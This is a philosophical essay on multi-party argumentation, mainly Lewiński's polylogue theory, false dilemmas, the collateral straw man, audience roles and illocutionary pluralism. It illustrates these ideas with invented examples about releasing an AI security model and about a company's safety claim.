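Walton gives a more thorough defence in a passage quoted in Lewiński's *Argumentative Discussion* (2019). He accepts that a deliberation may involve large groups and many proposals, but holds that the argument on any given point still has only two sides. Blair similarly wrote in his commentary that any number of people may take part, but that each can only be for a given claim, against it or undecided. He counts people as "against" a claim whether they simply deny it or hold a contrary position.

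This argument is strong when applied to the committee. The open question "Who should win?" becomes three yes-or-no questions, one for each candidate. A and D both say no to C's candidate, but on A's candidate, A says yes and D says no. Together, the answers record every agreement and disagreement in the room, including the one between A and D. The earlier analysis missed that disagreement because the analyst asked only about C's candidate.

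Lewiński accepts much of this. In his paper on speech acts, he says that each answer to an open question "can and indeed should be" weighed for and against. But he gives this weighing only a supporting role, because the parties finally have to compare the options. One option may be better than two others in one respect, but in another respect worse than one of them and equal to the other. A candidate may deserve a prize on every ground that anyone mentions and still lose to someone who deserves it more. *Argumentative Discussion* marks this distinction by calling the claim that X should win a "side" when the alternative is that X should not, and a "position" when the alternatives are that Y or Z should.

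Defenders of the two-party model can reply that a discussion for and against X need not ignore Z, since an opponent of X can object that Z is better. But the difficulty returns when the scores form a cycle, because every candidate then faces the objection that another is better on most criteria. If the committee treats that objection as decisive, it will reject all three candidates, although it has a prize to award. Each of the three discussions may be sound, but none of them includes the requirement that exactly one candidate be chosen.

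The remaining defence of two-party analysis is that it suits some purposes. Judging whether Shell's advertorial gives good reasons for its conclusion requires the text, the objections and a standard of good argument. The views of rival oil companies would be a distraction. Aakhus and Lewiński concede this. They describe two-party assumptions as simplifications that make models tidy and efficient, and say these may be enough for judging a single argument or arguer. They also call the two-party method adequate, "even necessary", for the parts of a dispute in which two parties clash.

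Blair worried instead about the evidence. He would have preferred historical cases to invented ones, and he suspected that what looks like a three-sided argument in politics is often a set of bargains. Canada's minority government, he wrote, won the support of opposition parties by putting enough of what each wanted into its bills. A government trading concessions can deal with each party separately, so a two-party diagram describes this well. But Blair still expected to find many-party arguments among law partners dividing the year's profits, in a university department revising its curriculum and in a family planning a holiday.

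Of these defenders, only Blair was answering Lewiński. Van Rees replied to Bonevac eleven years before the committee example was published, and Walton's remark and Prakken's stipulation also predate it. They defend the two-party model in general, and none explains how to evaluate the committee's discussion as a whole.

### Which part of the argument survives

Premise 3 still holds when the critics have rival positions. An analyst who merges them into one party will attribute to one critic an objection that damages that critic's own case, and may conclude that a side won when it has no answer to the question. The defence based on yes-or-no questions avoids these errors by asking a separate question about each candidate, but then the critics are no longer merged.

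Premise 4 is only partly true. Lewiński suspects that assembling a polylogue from pairs commits a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole. But a complete set of pairs can preserve every disagreement, and for the flights it also gives the right result. However, the pairs lack rules for the dispute as a whole. The parties need to know whether a statement made to one opponent binds them in front of another, and how the separate results combine into an answer. A theorist who supplies these rules can still build the model from two-party exchanges, but the model would have more than two parties.

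This is close to what Lewiński himself proposed in 2011, when he wanted a many-party model that differed from the two-party one in as few ways as possible. He kept the basic rules of argument and listed what might need to change: who has to respond to a challenge and which criticisms come first, whether all the parties must share their starting points, whether replies to different opponents must be consistent, and whether the winner has to defeat one opponent or all of them. In the example of X, Y and Z, the committee would have three winners if beating one rival were enough, and none if a winner had to beat both.

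## Rival answers to one question, and two fallacies they make possible

The prize committee had to answer "Who should win?", which is not a yes-or-no question. The wording of a question limits the positions people can take on it. A yes-or-no question allows two contradictory sides, one of which must be right. An open question, which usually begins with a word like "who", "what" or "how", allows any number of contrary positions, and all of them may be wrong. Lewiński describes two fallacies people can commit when they argue about an open question as if it had only two sides.

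### Two questions about one system

Suppose a company has built an AI model that finds security flaws in software and asks its advisers, "Is this system safe?" Ann says yes and Ben says no. If Ben shows that the system is unsafe, he also shows that Ann is wrong, which settles the question.

The company then asks, "On what terms should it be released?" This time it gets four answers:

- Ann would release the model to everyone.
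- Ben would release it to everyone with the flaw-finding function switched off.
- Carla would release it only to security teams that the company has vetted.
- Dev would not release it.

Carla argues that after an open release criminals would find flaws faster than anyone could fix them. If she is right, Ann's answer fails. But Carla has not shown that vetting works, and Ben and Dev can use her argument too. To prove her own answer by elimination, she would also have to refute Ben and Dev and show that nobody had overlooked a better answer. All four have overlooked at least one candidate, which is to give everyone the restricted version and vetted teams the full version.

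An answer to the safety question does not settle the question about terms, because a model that is too dangerous for the public may be safe enough for a vetted team. A safety case deals with this by specifying a use and a setting in its main claim, but by then somebody has already chosen the terms. A reviewer who accepts a safety case for Carla's plan agrees that it is acceptably safe, but has not compared it with Ben's.

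Researchers can also create two sides by asking a yes-or-no question. Lewiński gives the example of Peldszus and Stede, who study how computers can extract arguments from texts. They collected short texts that people had written in reply to questions such as whether shopping malls should open on Sundays, and analysed each one as an exchange between a proponent and a challenger. The analysis suits the texts, but the question had already limited the writers to two sides. The linguist Roberts, by contrast, takes the standard question behind a conversation to be an open one.

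### Reasons that favour one option over another

Anyone who defends one of several answers needs reasons that compare it with the others. In the example of the three flights, a 14-hour journey was a reason to prefer British Airways to American Airlines, but not to Air Canada. Philosophers call such reasons contrastive. In their *Informal Logic* review of Lewiński and Aakhus's *Argumentation in Complex Communication*, Scott Aikin and Alice Grosu (2025) focus on this idea because they consider it the most philosophically robust in the book.

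On a simple view, a reason connects evidence to the claim it supports. Contrastivists add a third element, the set of alternatives that the evidence rules out. In Aikin and Grosu's example, Arnold arrives for lunch and finds Alyssa with a tall iced glass of light brown liquid, a lemon wedge and a straw. If the menu offers water, cola, hot tea and iced tea, he has a very good reason to think she is drinking iced tea. If it also offers Long Island Iced Tea, which is mostly spirits and looks the same, he doesn't, even though he sees the same glass.

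Comparisons between AI systems work the same way. If the company shows that its model refuses more harmful requests than a competitor's, it has given a reason to prefer its model to the competitor's, but it has not yet given Dev a reason to prefer releasing the model to not releasing it.

Contrastive reasons explain how the same argument can be good against one opponent and bad against another, since different opponents bring up different alternatives. Lewiński and Aakhus derive from this the norm that parties to a polylogue should "make a relevant expansion of a disagreement space". Parties argue well when they have explored and debated all the relevant alternatives. A party may offer reasons that work against only some of the alternatives, but not in order to avoid the rest. Aikin and Grosu say that someone who avoids alternatives this way has "curated" the options to suit the reasons.

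Aikin and Grosu find the idea useful for interpreting arguments, but they see two problems with it as a theory of reasons. One is that it makes reasons fragile. Colin comes home at two in the morning and wakes Marjorie, who sees him brushing his teeth and looks at the clock. She has good evidence that he came home late, rather than that he came home early or that the cat woke her. The next morning Colin suggests that she dreamed it. Nothing she saw rules that out, so if every new alternative counts, Colin can undermine her evidence just by mentioning one.

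The norm covers only relevant alternatives, so somebody has to decide whether Colin's is relevant. The burden-of-proof rule for two-party discussions helps a little. If Colin asserts that Marjorie was dreaming, she can ask him to defend the assertion. But if he only asks how she knows she wasn't, he has made no assertion to defend.

A multiple-choice question illustrates the other problem. Is the capital of the Yukon called New York City, Amsterdam, São Paulo or Whitehorse? Someone who knows nothing about the Yukon can correctly choose Whitehorse by rejecting the other three. But they have found no evidence for Whitehorse itself, and Aikin and Grosu think such a person would do well to look it up. Elimination supports the remaining option only if there is an independent reason to think the list contains the right answer. Similarly, if a company compares its release plan only with reckless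 ones, its plan will come out best, but perhaps only because the alternatives are so bad.

### False dilemma: the logicians' account

Someone who curates the options until only two are left, and then treats those two as the only ones, commits a false dilemma. Carla would do so if she argued that the company must release the model either to everyone or to vetted teams, and that since it can't release it to everyone, it must choose the vetted teams. Her argument has this form:

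- A or B.
- Not A.
- Therefore B.

The form is valid, so if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. But the premise "A or B" is wrong because it leaves out Ben and Dev. Logicians have not always considered this kind of error their concern. Lewiński quotes the textbook by Copi and Cohen, who wrote that from a strictly logical point of view the dilemma is "not of special interest or importance".

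Tomić (2021), in *The Distinction Between False Dilemma and False Disjunctive Syllogism*, gives the example of an argument that either a physician should prescribe pills or the symptoms will remain. The symptoms must not remain, so the physician should prescribe pills. A critic can add other treatments, such as regular exercise or coaching to reduce stress, and then the conclusion no longer follows. Tomić holds that these additions show both original options to be false, but that is not always true. If releasing the model to vetted teams is the right choice, then Carla's "A or B" is true even though it omits two people's answers. Her premises and conclusion would all be true, but she would have given Ben and Dev no reason to accept "A or B".

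Tomić also describes the opposite mistake, treating two compatible options as if they excluded each other. For example, someone might argue that a country either keeps immigration at its present level or helps refugees near the conflict they are fleeing, and that because it helps them there, it does not keep immigration at its present level. But it could do both, just as the software company could combine Ben's plan with Carla's.

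Conces and Walters (2023) argued that the false dilemma is a formal fallacy, meaning one with an invalid form. They put the missing option back into the premise, which gives "A or B or C; not A; therefore B", and that is invalid. Tomić (2024), in *Is False Dilemma Really a Formal Fallacy?*, replies that they have shown a different argument to be invalid. The original is still valid, and the new option defeats it without refuting it. She adds that their method would make any argument a formal fallacy. For example, "If C or D, then K; C or D; therefore K" is valid, but if the second premise is expanded to "C or D or N", the conclusion no longer follows. Tomić is right, so the logicians' explanation still depends on the content of the premise.

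Tomić reserves the name "false dilemma" for a longer kind of argument, in which the arguer traces both options to their consequences. For example, you either confront your boss about his unfair treatment of a colleague or avoid the subject. If you confront him, he will carry on because you dared to criticise him, and if you avoid the subject, he will carry on because nobody has challenged him. So he will carry on either way. The arguer has overlooked a third option, going to the human resources department. Lewiński uses the name more widely, for any unjustified reduction of an issue to two options.

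Some of Tomić's dilemmas leave out no options. In one, schools want to add training in emotional literacy or training in virtues. Emotional literacy would cost much more and virtues would require extensive changes to the courses, so the schools face one burden or the other. All of this may be true, but the argument omits the benefits, such as less suffering or less aggression. It needs a fuller account of the two options, so bringing in a third party with another proposal would not help.

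### False dilemma: the pragma-dialectical account

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst, in a 1992 book that Lewiński quotes, explain the false dilemma as a confusion between contrary and contradictory positions. In their account it combines with the argument from ignorance, in which someone treats the failure to prove a claim as proof that it is false. A director of the software company might say that nobody has proved open release to be safe, so it is unsafe, and therefore the company must shelve the model. Neither step is justified, because the lack of a proof does not show that open release is unsafe, and even if it is unsafe, Ben's and Carla's plans are still available.

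They place this fallacy in the concluding stage of a critical discussion, where the parties decide what the defence has achieved. Lewiński thinks the trouble starts much earlier. The "options" that the arguer ignores are positions, and parties put forward their positions in the first stage, the confrontation, where the freedom rule applies. He points out that in the original theory this rule covers two people and protects a claim and its denial. He would extend it so that all parties to a polylogue may advance and discuss their positions, including contrary ones. Under the extended rule, a false dilemma is a fallacy because it shuts other positions out of the discussion.

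### Morsi, Shafiq and Sabahy

Lewiński's example is Egypt's 2012 presidential election, the country's first free one, held after an uprising ended President Mubarak's thirty-year rule. Three answers to the question "Who should govern Egypt?" dominated the public debate. Morsi, of the Muslim Brotherhood, called himself the candidate of the revolution and promised to bring down a corrupt regime. Shafiq, an official of the old regime, said, "I represent stability and they represent chaos". Sabahy supported neither a return of Mubarak's regime nor continued domination by the Islamists.

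Each candidate's answer combines views on two matters:

| Candidate | Break with the old regime? | Islamist government? |
|---|---|---|
| Morsi | Yes | Yes |
| Shafiq | No | No |
| Sabahy | Yes | No |

Morsi and Shafiq disagree on both points. When they debate each other, an argument against the old regime sounds like an argument for the Muslim Brotherhood, and an argument against the Brotherhood sounds like an argument for the old regime. Lewiński remarks that if they share anything, it is the belief that when one of them is wrong the other must be right. Their vocabulary consists of opposites, such as corrupt and legitimate, civil and sectarian, and stability and chaos. Sabahy agrees with each of them on one point, so his candidacy alone shows that a voter can reject one man without accepting the other.

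It is less clear that Morsi or Shafiq broke the freedom rule. Neither prevented Sabahy from speaking, and Lewiński quotes Sabahy doing so. A candidate who talks as if he had only one rival may mislead voters, but he does not silence anyone. The rule fits better where somebody controls access, such as a broadcaster who invites only two candidates to a debate, although the broadcaster would not be one of the parties. Lewiński writes only that a person who reduces an open set of positions to a dichotomy "may be guilty" of the fallacy.

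The election's two rounds also complicate the example. Only Morsi and Shafiq reached the second, so from then on "Which of these two should be president?" had two answers, while "Who should govern Egypt?" still had more. Lewiński does not say which round the candidates' statements come from. A speech that presents the choice as Morsi or Shafiq might be a false dilemma before the first round and an accurate description of the ballot after it.

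### The collateral straw man

In an ordinary straw man, a critic misrepresents a position to make it easier to refute. In Lewiński's example, a student reports good progress on a thesis because many chapters are complete. The supervisor replaces "many" with "everything" and asks why, if everything is done, the student doesn't submit it tomorrow.

The collateral straw man needs a third person. Lewiński illustrates it with a constructed exchange between the three Egyptian candidates, loosely paraphrased from actual discussions. Morsi says that the people of Egypt want a new Islamic order. Shafiq warns that if the revolution continues, the country will become a second Iran. Sabahy objects that an Islamic republic is neither a necessary nor a welcome result of removing Mubarak. Shafiq then accuses Sabahy of contradicting himself, claiming that Sabahy just said Egyptians crave an Islamic order,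 and Sabahy has to explain that Morsi said it.

Critics can build a straw man by misquoting, quoting selectively, attacking only the weak parts of a position, or inventing an opponent. Shafiq instead reports accurately what a real opponent said but attributes it to the wrong opponent. Checking the quotation would not expose the mistake, because somebody did say it moments earlier in the same debate. Listeners who remember hearing the words may well accept the charge.

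Shafiq's mistake is also easy to make because Morsi and Sabahy do agree that the old regime should go. Lewiński, drawing on Sylvan, distinguishes the common ground that all parties share from the local common ground that only some of them share. Shafiq attacks the local common ground between Morsi and Sabahy and assumes that they agree about everything else too. Ann could make the same mistake in the dispute over the security model. If she told Carla that keeping the model from everyone would leave software owners without protection, she would be answering Dev's position. Carla wants to restrict the model to vetted teams, which may include the people who protect the software.

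An analyst who sorted the Egyptian debate into camps for and against the regime would make the same mistake as Shafiq, keeping one list of commitments for Morsi and Sabahy. That list would contain both "Egyptians want an Islamic order" and "An Islamic republic would be unwelcome", so Shafiq's charge of inconsistency would look fair. This is a stronger objection to merging parties than the one about lost positions, because it shows that merging can lead the analyst to blame the victim of the fallacy.

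Lewiński put the exchange together from loose paraphrases, so it is weak evidence of how often arguers do this or how often it works.

### Whether the fallacies need a many-party theory

Lewiński first presented the two fallacies at a conference in 2013, where Cathal Woods commented on his paper. According to *OSSA Day 1*, notes on the session from the blog The Non Sequitur, Woods said that having many parties may create the occasion for the fallacy but is not what makes it a fallacy. Lewiński (2013), in *Response to my commentator*, quotes him as thinking that the false dilemma does not even require an analysis in terms of dialogue, because the form is valid, one premise is bad, and evaluating an argument includes evaluating its premises.

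Lewiński answers that judging premises is not a task for argumentation theory, unless the theory is to cover all knowledge. He can spot some fallacies in a nuclear physicist's paper, but he can hardly check whether her specialised premises are complete. If an incomplete list of options were only a bad premise, the false dilemma would fall outside his field, which he wouldn't want.

This is partly a complaint about what the subject would cover, and Woods could accept the consequence. Lewiński's own account also requires expertise, since an analyst who asks whether the parties have considered every relevant alternative must know which alternatives are relevant, and in the physicist's case only another physicist will know that.

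Lewiński could make a better argument. When someone in the dispute is already defending a third position, an analyst can see that "A or B" leaves it out without knowing whether the position is any good. The analyst only has to look at what the parties have said in public, which was Hamblin's reason for keeping lists of commitments. Sabahy's position, for example, is on the record, so an analyst can see when someone has ignored it. This test will not catch every false dilemma, but it requires no knowledge of Egyptian politics beyond the debate itself.

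Lewiński also makes a logical objection that fails. Woods had said that a false dilemma uses a false "A or B" and concludes from the falsity of one option that the other is correct. Lewiński replies that if "A or B" is false, then both options are false, so nobody could draw that conclusion without a blatant error of logic. But the arguer believes, or pretends, that "A or B" is true, and reasons validly from that false premise, as people often do.

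The physician and the patient are a harder case for Lewiński. A physician who says that the choice is between pills and continued symptoms commits the false dilemma fallacy, even though only two people are present and neither is defending exercise. Lewiński could call the patient's private weighing of treatments an "inner polylogue", but then he would be counting options instead of parties who argue for them. A question with more than two answers is enough to make a false dilemma possible. A third party who argues for the omitted answer makes the fallacy easier to notice and has a reason to complain about it.

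Someone who prefers two-party models could also remove the Egyptian dilemma by asking two yes-or-no questions, one about the old regime and one about Islamist government. Sabahy's position is then "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. This works because the candidates' differences divide neatly into two questions. It would be harder with the four release plans, where each new plan could require another question.

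Lewiński concedes that two-party theories can easily recognise the collateral straw man. Pragma-dialecticians already forbid the straw man, and Sabahy never put forward the position that Shafiq attacked, so an analyst who considers only those two men will reach the right verdict. But the analyst will think Shafiq invented the opponent he attacked, when that opponent was a real third party, and so will miss why the accusation sounded plausible. Lewiński claims only that explaining why it sounded plausible requires a third party, which seems correct.

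In both cases, existing rules already identify the mistake, and a many-party theory explains more about how it happens. Lewiński writes that, by Occam's razor, theorists should take polylogues seriously only as long as doing so helps them discover and describe things such as fallacies. A case that the two-party rules misjudged would meet that standard more clearly. Lewiński mentions that some arguments may be fallacies between two people but acceptable among several, and suggests that certain kinds of irrelevance might be examples.

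Suppose Carla asks how the company would vet the security teams, and the company replies by explaining how it would switch off the flaw-finding function. The reply is evasive as an answer to Carla, but Ben may have been waiting for it. Lewiński gives no worked example of this kind. An analyst who split the dispute into pairs could still handle this one by treating the reply as part of the company's exchange with Ben.

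## Addressees, bystanders and judges, and what one statement does to each

Carla took the software company's reply about the flaw-finding function as an evasion, while Ben took it as an answer. This is hard to explain with the two-party model, in which each utterance has one effect on one hearer. The model also doesn't account well for people who listen without taking a side, such as a director who will choose the terms of release or a customer who reads about the dispute a week later.

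### Who is listening

In *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman argued that the word "hearer" lumps together people in different situations. He called those with an accepted place in a conversation ratified participants. A speaker may address only some of them, as when someone at a dinner for six asks one guest a question while the other four listen. Anyone else within earshot is a bystander. Bystanders who hear the talk by chance are overhearers, and those who try to hear it are eavesdroppers. A guest who daydreams is still a ratified participant, while a waiter who hears every word is not.

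Goffman also divided the speaker into three roles. The animator utters the words, the author chooses them, and the principal is the one whose position they express. If a press officer reads out a company statement that a lawyer wrote, the press officer is the animator, the lawyer is the author and the company is the principal. The principal is committed to what the statement claims, so critics who want the claim defended should go to the company.

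Lewiński's *Illocutionary pluralism* (2021) reports that the psychologists Herbert Clark and Thomas Carlson argued in 1982 that speakers perform two acts with every utterance. The first, such as a question or a promise, is directed at the addressee. The second, which they called an informative, lets all the participants, including those not addressed, know what the first act is. If Ann asks Barbara the time while Charles is in the conversation, she asks Barbara a question and informs both Barbara and Charles that she is asking it.

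Lewiński thinks the second act is unnecessary, because nobody needs to be told "I hereby inform you that I am asking the time". He also objects that the theory reserves the main act for the addressee. In one of Clark and Carlson's examples, Ann says to Barbara, in front of Charles, "I insist that Charles tell you the joke about the two Irishmen." Ann is talking to Barbara, but Charles is the one who now has to tell the joke.

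Speakers also fit their words to what the participants know. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, give the example of pointing at an empty chair and saying "That woman is named Veronica". People who saw a woman sitting there a moment ago will understand, but anyone who has just come in will be baffled. People who read a document written for somebody else are often in the newcomer's position.

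In 1988 the linguist Stephen Levinson broke Goffman's roles down into simpler questions. Does the speaker address this person? Is the message meant for them? Are they a participant? Can they receive the message directly? The answers can combine in ways that Goffman's categories don't capture. For example, a manager tells a secretary that the invoices must go out today, and the secretary tells the accounts department. Levinson would call the secretary an intermediary, because the manager addresses her but the message is meant for the accounts department, which he would call the ultimate destination. He also described a targeted overhearer, who has no part in the conversation but whom the speaker wants to reach. For example, a passenger who complains loudly to a friend about people who play music on trains may want someone nearby to hear.

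### Who has to be persuaded

Rhetoric, the study of persuasion, starts from the people a speaker wants to win over. In *The New Rhetoric* (1958), Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca defined an audience as everyone a speaker wants to influence by arguing. This may not be everyone in the room. For example, a head of government may give up on persuading the opposition in parliament and argue only for the votes of a majority.

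They called an audience composite when its members differ in character, loyalties or functions, so an argument that pleases one group may offend another. They also described a universal audience, which consists of all reasonable people as the speaker imagines them. An argument addressed to it has to rely on reasons that would hold for anyone. But speakers in different periods have had different ideas of who is reasonable, and an imagined audience cannot correct the speaker's mistakes.

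Van Eemeren, the pragma-dialectician, separates the person a speaker talks to from the person the speaker is trying to convince. In a newspaper interview, a politician speaks only to a journalist but wants to persuade swing voters, so the voters are the primary audience and the journalist is secondary. Lewiński regards this as a way of fitting three parties into a two-party model, because the voters become the opponent and the journalist becomes a sort of messenger. But unlike a usual opponent, the voters cannot ask the politician to justify a claim.

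In *The Philosophy of Argument* (1999), the philosopher Trudy Govier called the readers of a newspaper or the viewers of a broadcast a noninteractive audience. They are usually a mixed group, and the arguer cannot find out what they accept, which objections they have or whether an answer satisfied them. Govier concluded that the audience's acceptance is therefore of little use as a test of such arguments. For the same reason, the arguer and the audience cannot go through the opening stage of a critical discussion, in which the two sides settle their common starting points.

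Rudi Palmieri and Sabrina Mazzali-Lurati (2016) take a more practical approach to documents with many readers. They combine Goffman's roles with the business studies idea of a stakeholder, meaning anyone who affects an organisation's actions or is affected by them. A text stakeholder is someone whose interest raises an issue that the text must address to achieve its aim. Their example is the document in which a company defends itself against a hostile takeover. For each stakeholder, the analyst notes the person's role in the communication, their interest and the issue it raises. A shareholder may want to know whether the bid undervalues the company, while an employee may want to know which owner would keep the factory open. This explains why a document contains arguments that would be irrelevant if it had a single reader.

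In *Le trilogue argumentatif* (1996), the French linguist Christian Plantin describes an argumentative situation with three roles: proponent, opponent and third party. The third party keeps the question open, taking both sides seriously without having accepted either. Judges and voters can have this role, and so can anyone who listens to a quarrel and cannot decide who is right. People can change roles, so a third party who is convinced by the proponent may start arguing for the proponent's side.

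Plantin's third party defends no position and doubts both sides. The opponent in an elementary critical discussion also defends no position, but doubts only the proponent's claim. In the dispute over the security model, the company is the third party until it chooses the terms of release. Plantin's role includes people who only doubt. Lewiński's definition of a party leaves them out because they defend no position, so adding a third party does not turn an argument into a polylogue in his sense.

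Each of these roles entitles a person to do different things. The table shows the usual entitlements, which a venue's rules can change.

| Role | May speak? | Must the arguer answer them? | Do they decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Yes | Yes | Only by giving up the doubt |
| Participant whom the speaker is not addressing | Usually | If they raise an objection | Sometimes, as a committee member does |
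| Overhearer or eavesdropper | Only by breaking in | No | No |
| Audience that cannot answer back | No | Nobody can ask on their behalf unless an opponent does | Often, later, by voting or buying |
| Third party | Yes, mainly to ask questions | Yes, if they are to be convinced | If they have the authority |
| Judge | Yes, to ask and to rule | Yes | Yes |

Voters and customers often decide arguments in which they cannot speak. This may help explain the old puzzle of how a fallacy can be unreasonable and still convince people. Lewiński points to experiments in which ordinary people were good at spotting fallacies, and the victim of a fallacy has every reason to protest. But the arguer may be trying to convince the onlookers rather than the victim. A speaker who calls his opponent too naive to see the evidence of vote-rigging will not persuade her that she is naive, but he may persuade the onlookers.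 She then has to either keep quiet or spend her time answering the insult.

Lewiński thinks the speaker has performed two acts here, making a bad counter-argument to the opponent and telling the onlookers that she is not competent to argue. He concedes that the explanation does not strictly require the second act, because the insult might simply lower the onlookers' opinion of her.

### Different acts towards different hearers

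In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished what people do in saying something from what happens because they said it. Someone who says "The ice is thin" may be giving a warning, which Austin called an illocutionary act. If the warning makes a skater turn back, then getting the skater to turn back is what he called a perlocutionary act. Oswald (2016), in *What About Perlocution?*, explains that Austin kept the two apart because a hearer can understand without complying, so a skater who hears the warning and skates on has still been warned.

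Speech act theorists have usually assumed that each utterance performs one main illocutionary act. "Can you pass me the salt?" might seem to perform two, a question and a request. John Searle ranked the acts in such cases, treating the request as the primary act, which the speaker performs by asking the question. Lewiński calls this vertical plurality, because the speaker performs one act through another. He argues that there is also horizontal plurality, in which a speaker performs several acts and none depends on another.

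Lewiński's simplest example has three friends at a picnic. Ann asks the other two what time it is. Barbara says, "Chris has a watch", and Chris says, "Three thirty." On Lewiński's reading, Barbara both apologised to Ann for not being able to help and asked Chris to answer, and she did neither by means of the other.

Lewiński calls this illocutionary pluralism. The speaker must intend each act and want the hearers concerned to recognise it, and it must be a familiar kind of act that people know how to respond to. The other hearers may or may not recognise it. Suppose Ann tells her friends at a restaurant that the only dessert left is chocolate mousse. Everyone may know that this is a warning to Daniel, who is allergic to chocolate, while only Edward knows that it also refutes him, because he had bet her that the kitchen never serves mousse so late.

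In his paper on argumentative polylogues, Lewiński works through two longer examples. The first is a remark at an academic conference. A commentator says that a paper is the best he has seen there. If he says so to the author alone, over a cigarette, it is a compliment and nothing more. But suppose he says it in the conference room during his commentary. He is on a panel of three that will award a prize. One of the other panel members thinks the paper is weak, the other has defended it, and he has so far been undecided. A colleague who was arrogant when discussing the commentator's own paper the day before is also in the room. According to Lewiński, the commentator now performs four acts:

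- He compliments the author.
- He tells the first panel member that he disagrees with her.
- He concedes the argument to the second.
- He ranks his colleague's work as inferior.

The colleague and other speakers in the room may also feel insulted, which Lewiński counts as an effect. He argues that the exchange is a single discussion, because what the commentator says to one person affects his standing with the others. For example, two of the three panel members now favour the paper. A pragma-dialectician might instead describe the scene as several separate discussions, like a chess master playing a row of opponents on different boards.

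The second example comes from the philosopher Mary Kate McGowan. A philosophy department needs a new chair. Peter, the current chair, says he is stepping down and someone must take over, but nobody volunteers. Jane, who has just joined and is the only woman, says she knows she isn't eligible, and asks, "but is Ralph eligible?" Ralph is a long-serving instructor and the only person of colour in the department. After a long silence, Jane says she only wants to be clear about the rules. Then she turns to Ralph and tells him it would be good for everyone if he were interested.

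Jane is asking for information about the rules. Lewiński thinks she is also proposing Ralph as a candidate, since asking whether someone qualifies is a common way of suggesting them. On his reading, she is also using the question to encourage Ralph to stand and to challenge her colleagues' unspoken assumption that the chair will be a white male full professor.

### One act with side effects

The rival view keeps a single illocutionary act and explains the rest as consequences. McGowan calls some of these consequences parallel acts. An utterance is a move in a conversation, but it can also change the score in other activities going on at the same time. Lewiński illustrates this with a scholar who advises a colleague to read certain books and thereby wins a bet for someone in the audience, who had predicted that he would quote Foucault again. The scholar performed one illocutionary act, advising,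 and may never hear about the bet. Parallel acts need no intention. A patient who calls a male nurse "doctor" is making a request, but also unintentionally reinforces the expectation that men are not nurses.

This view handles the conference remark well. The commentator asserts that the paper is the best he has seen. Anyone who has called it weak disagrees with him, and anyone who has praised it has his support, whether or not he was thinking of them. The disagreement and most of the concession therefore follow from one assertion together with what the panel members said earlier. The ranking follows from the word "best", which places every other paper he has seen below this one. Lewiński says that the commentator performs an act of ranking towards the arrogant colleague and merely risks offending the rest. The only difference is what the commentator intended, which nobody in the room can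 observe, so if the colleague complains, the commentator can deny having had him in mind.

The one-act view has more trouble explaining the concession. People discount compliments, and a commentator is expected to be kind, so the panel member who defended the paper would want to know whether the remark was the commentator's considered judgement or only good manners. If it was good manners, the commentator complimented the author without conceding anything, so the concession does not automatically follow from the compliment. But this shows only that the remark could be a compliment without being a concession. The panel would probably ask the commentator again before counting his vote.

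In the department example, the one-act view can treat Jane's question as a proposal made by asking about the rules. McGowan argues that the question changes what Jane's colleagues may do next, since they can no longer ignore Ralph without giving a reason, but McGowan does not count that change as an illocutionary act. Jane does encourage Ralph, but the strongest evidence for this is her next remark, where she addresses him as "you, Ralph". An analyst who takes the two remarks separately can say that Jane made a proposal with the first and encouraged Ralph with the second. Both examples are also constructed, and each comes with a description of what the speaker had in mind, which actual listeners would have to guess.

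Lewiński's best example is shorter. He imagines running a research project with a colleague of equal rank and employing a junior researcher on it. A deadline is close and he asks them both, "Can you do it by tomorrow?" To the colleague this is a request, which she can turn down if she has a good excuse. To the junior researcher it is a polite instruction. If both agree, the colleague is doing him a favour and the junior researcher is doing his job. Neither the request nor the instruction is a means to the other, and there is no obvious reason to call either one primary.

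It seems better to count two acts rather than one when the same words give two hearers different rights or duties, and neither set follows from the other. By this test, the question about the deadline contains two acts, while the conference remark may contain only one. One could still say that the speaker who asked about the deadline made a single request, with different consequences because of an employment contract, but this stretches the word "request" to cover something the junior researcher may not refuse.

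The test doesn't settle what a speaker did when the speaker and a hearer disagree about it. Of the three answers that Tenchini surveys in *Doing More Than One Thing in Saying*, Lewiński's relies on what the speaker openly intended, and Casey Rebecca Johnson's relies on how the hearers take the remark. Johnson (2023) calls her view illocutionary relativism in *Some Varieties of Illocutionary Pluralism*. Tenchini retells Johnson's example of Lauren, who says that she gets annoyed when the bus is late. Lauren means to explain why she has been quiet, but one friend hears a complaint, and another, who once borrowed her bicycle, hears a request. On Johnson's view, the remark is an explanation, a complaint and a request, each relative to one person's perspective.

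Paolo Labinaz objects that both accounts stop too early. He argues that rights and duties take effect only if the people involved accept them. This may require several more turns, in which a speaker can correct a hearer or back down. His account suits a face-to-face meeting such as Jane's, but it is harder to apply to a published document, because its writers may never learn how most readers understood it.

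### Four readers of one safety claim

In an invented example, a company's safety report states, "With the monitoring described here, the model is acceptably safe for use as a coding assistant." The law requires the company to certify this to a regulator before release. An outside evaluator has already told the company that monitoring alone is not enough. A customer is deciding whether to buy access, and a critic has said publicly that the company should not release the model at all.

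The regulator is the addressee, and under this law the sentence is a certification. It makes the company answerable to the regulator in a way that the same words on its blog would not. This is a problem for the one-act view, because certifying is more than an effect the sentence has on an official. The law makes the words a certification when the company submits them.

The evaluator reads the sentence as a rejection of its advice because it had said that monitoring isn't enough, and the company now asserts that it is. We don't need to assume a separate speech act of rejection to explain this. Whether the company had the evaluator in mind when it drafted the sentence or had forgotten the advice, it owes the evaluator the same defence of its claim.

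For the customer, the sentence's meaning depends largely on who is supposed to do the monitoring. If the company runs it, the sentence could be a promise to keep it running. If the customer runs it, the sentence is closer to an instruction, and a customer who neglects the monitoring is using the model in a way the claim does not cover. The company might also say that it was only describing the conditions of its tests. Such vagueness can be deliberate. Lewiński recalls a professor with jobs to fill who told him, before he had finished his doctorate, "I'm sure I'll see you soon", which could have been a prediction, encouraging praise, a promise or a job offer. A student who needed work was unlikely to ask which. A small customer may also be reluctant to press a large supplier, although a contract could settle the matter.

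The critic is not an addressee, though the company surely expected her to read the report. The sentence contradicts her if she opposes release because she thinks the model is dangerous, but not if her reason is that each new model pushes competitors to hurry. She might also announce that the company has admitted the model is unsafe without monitoring. The company admitted no such thing, since it made no claim about the model without monitoring. Johnson's relativism would apparently have to count the sentence as an admission relative to the critic, at least if responding to it as people conventionally respond to an admission is enough to make it one. That is a good reason not to let a reader's reaction determine what a company has committed itself to.

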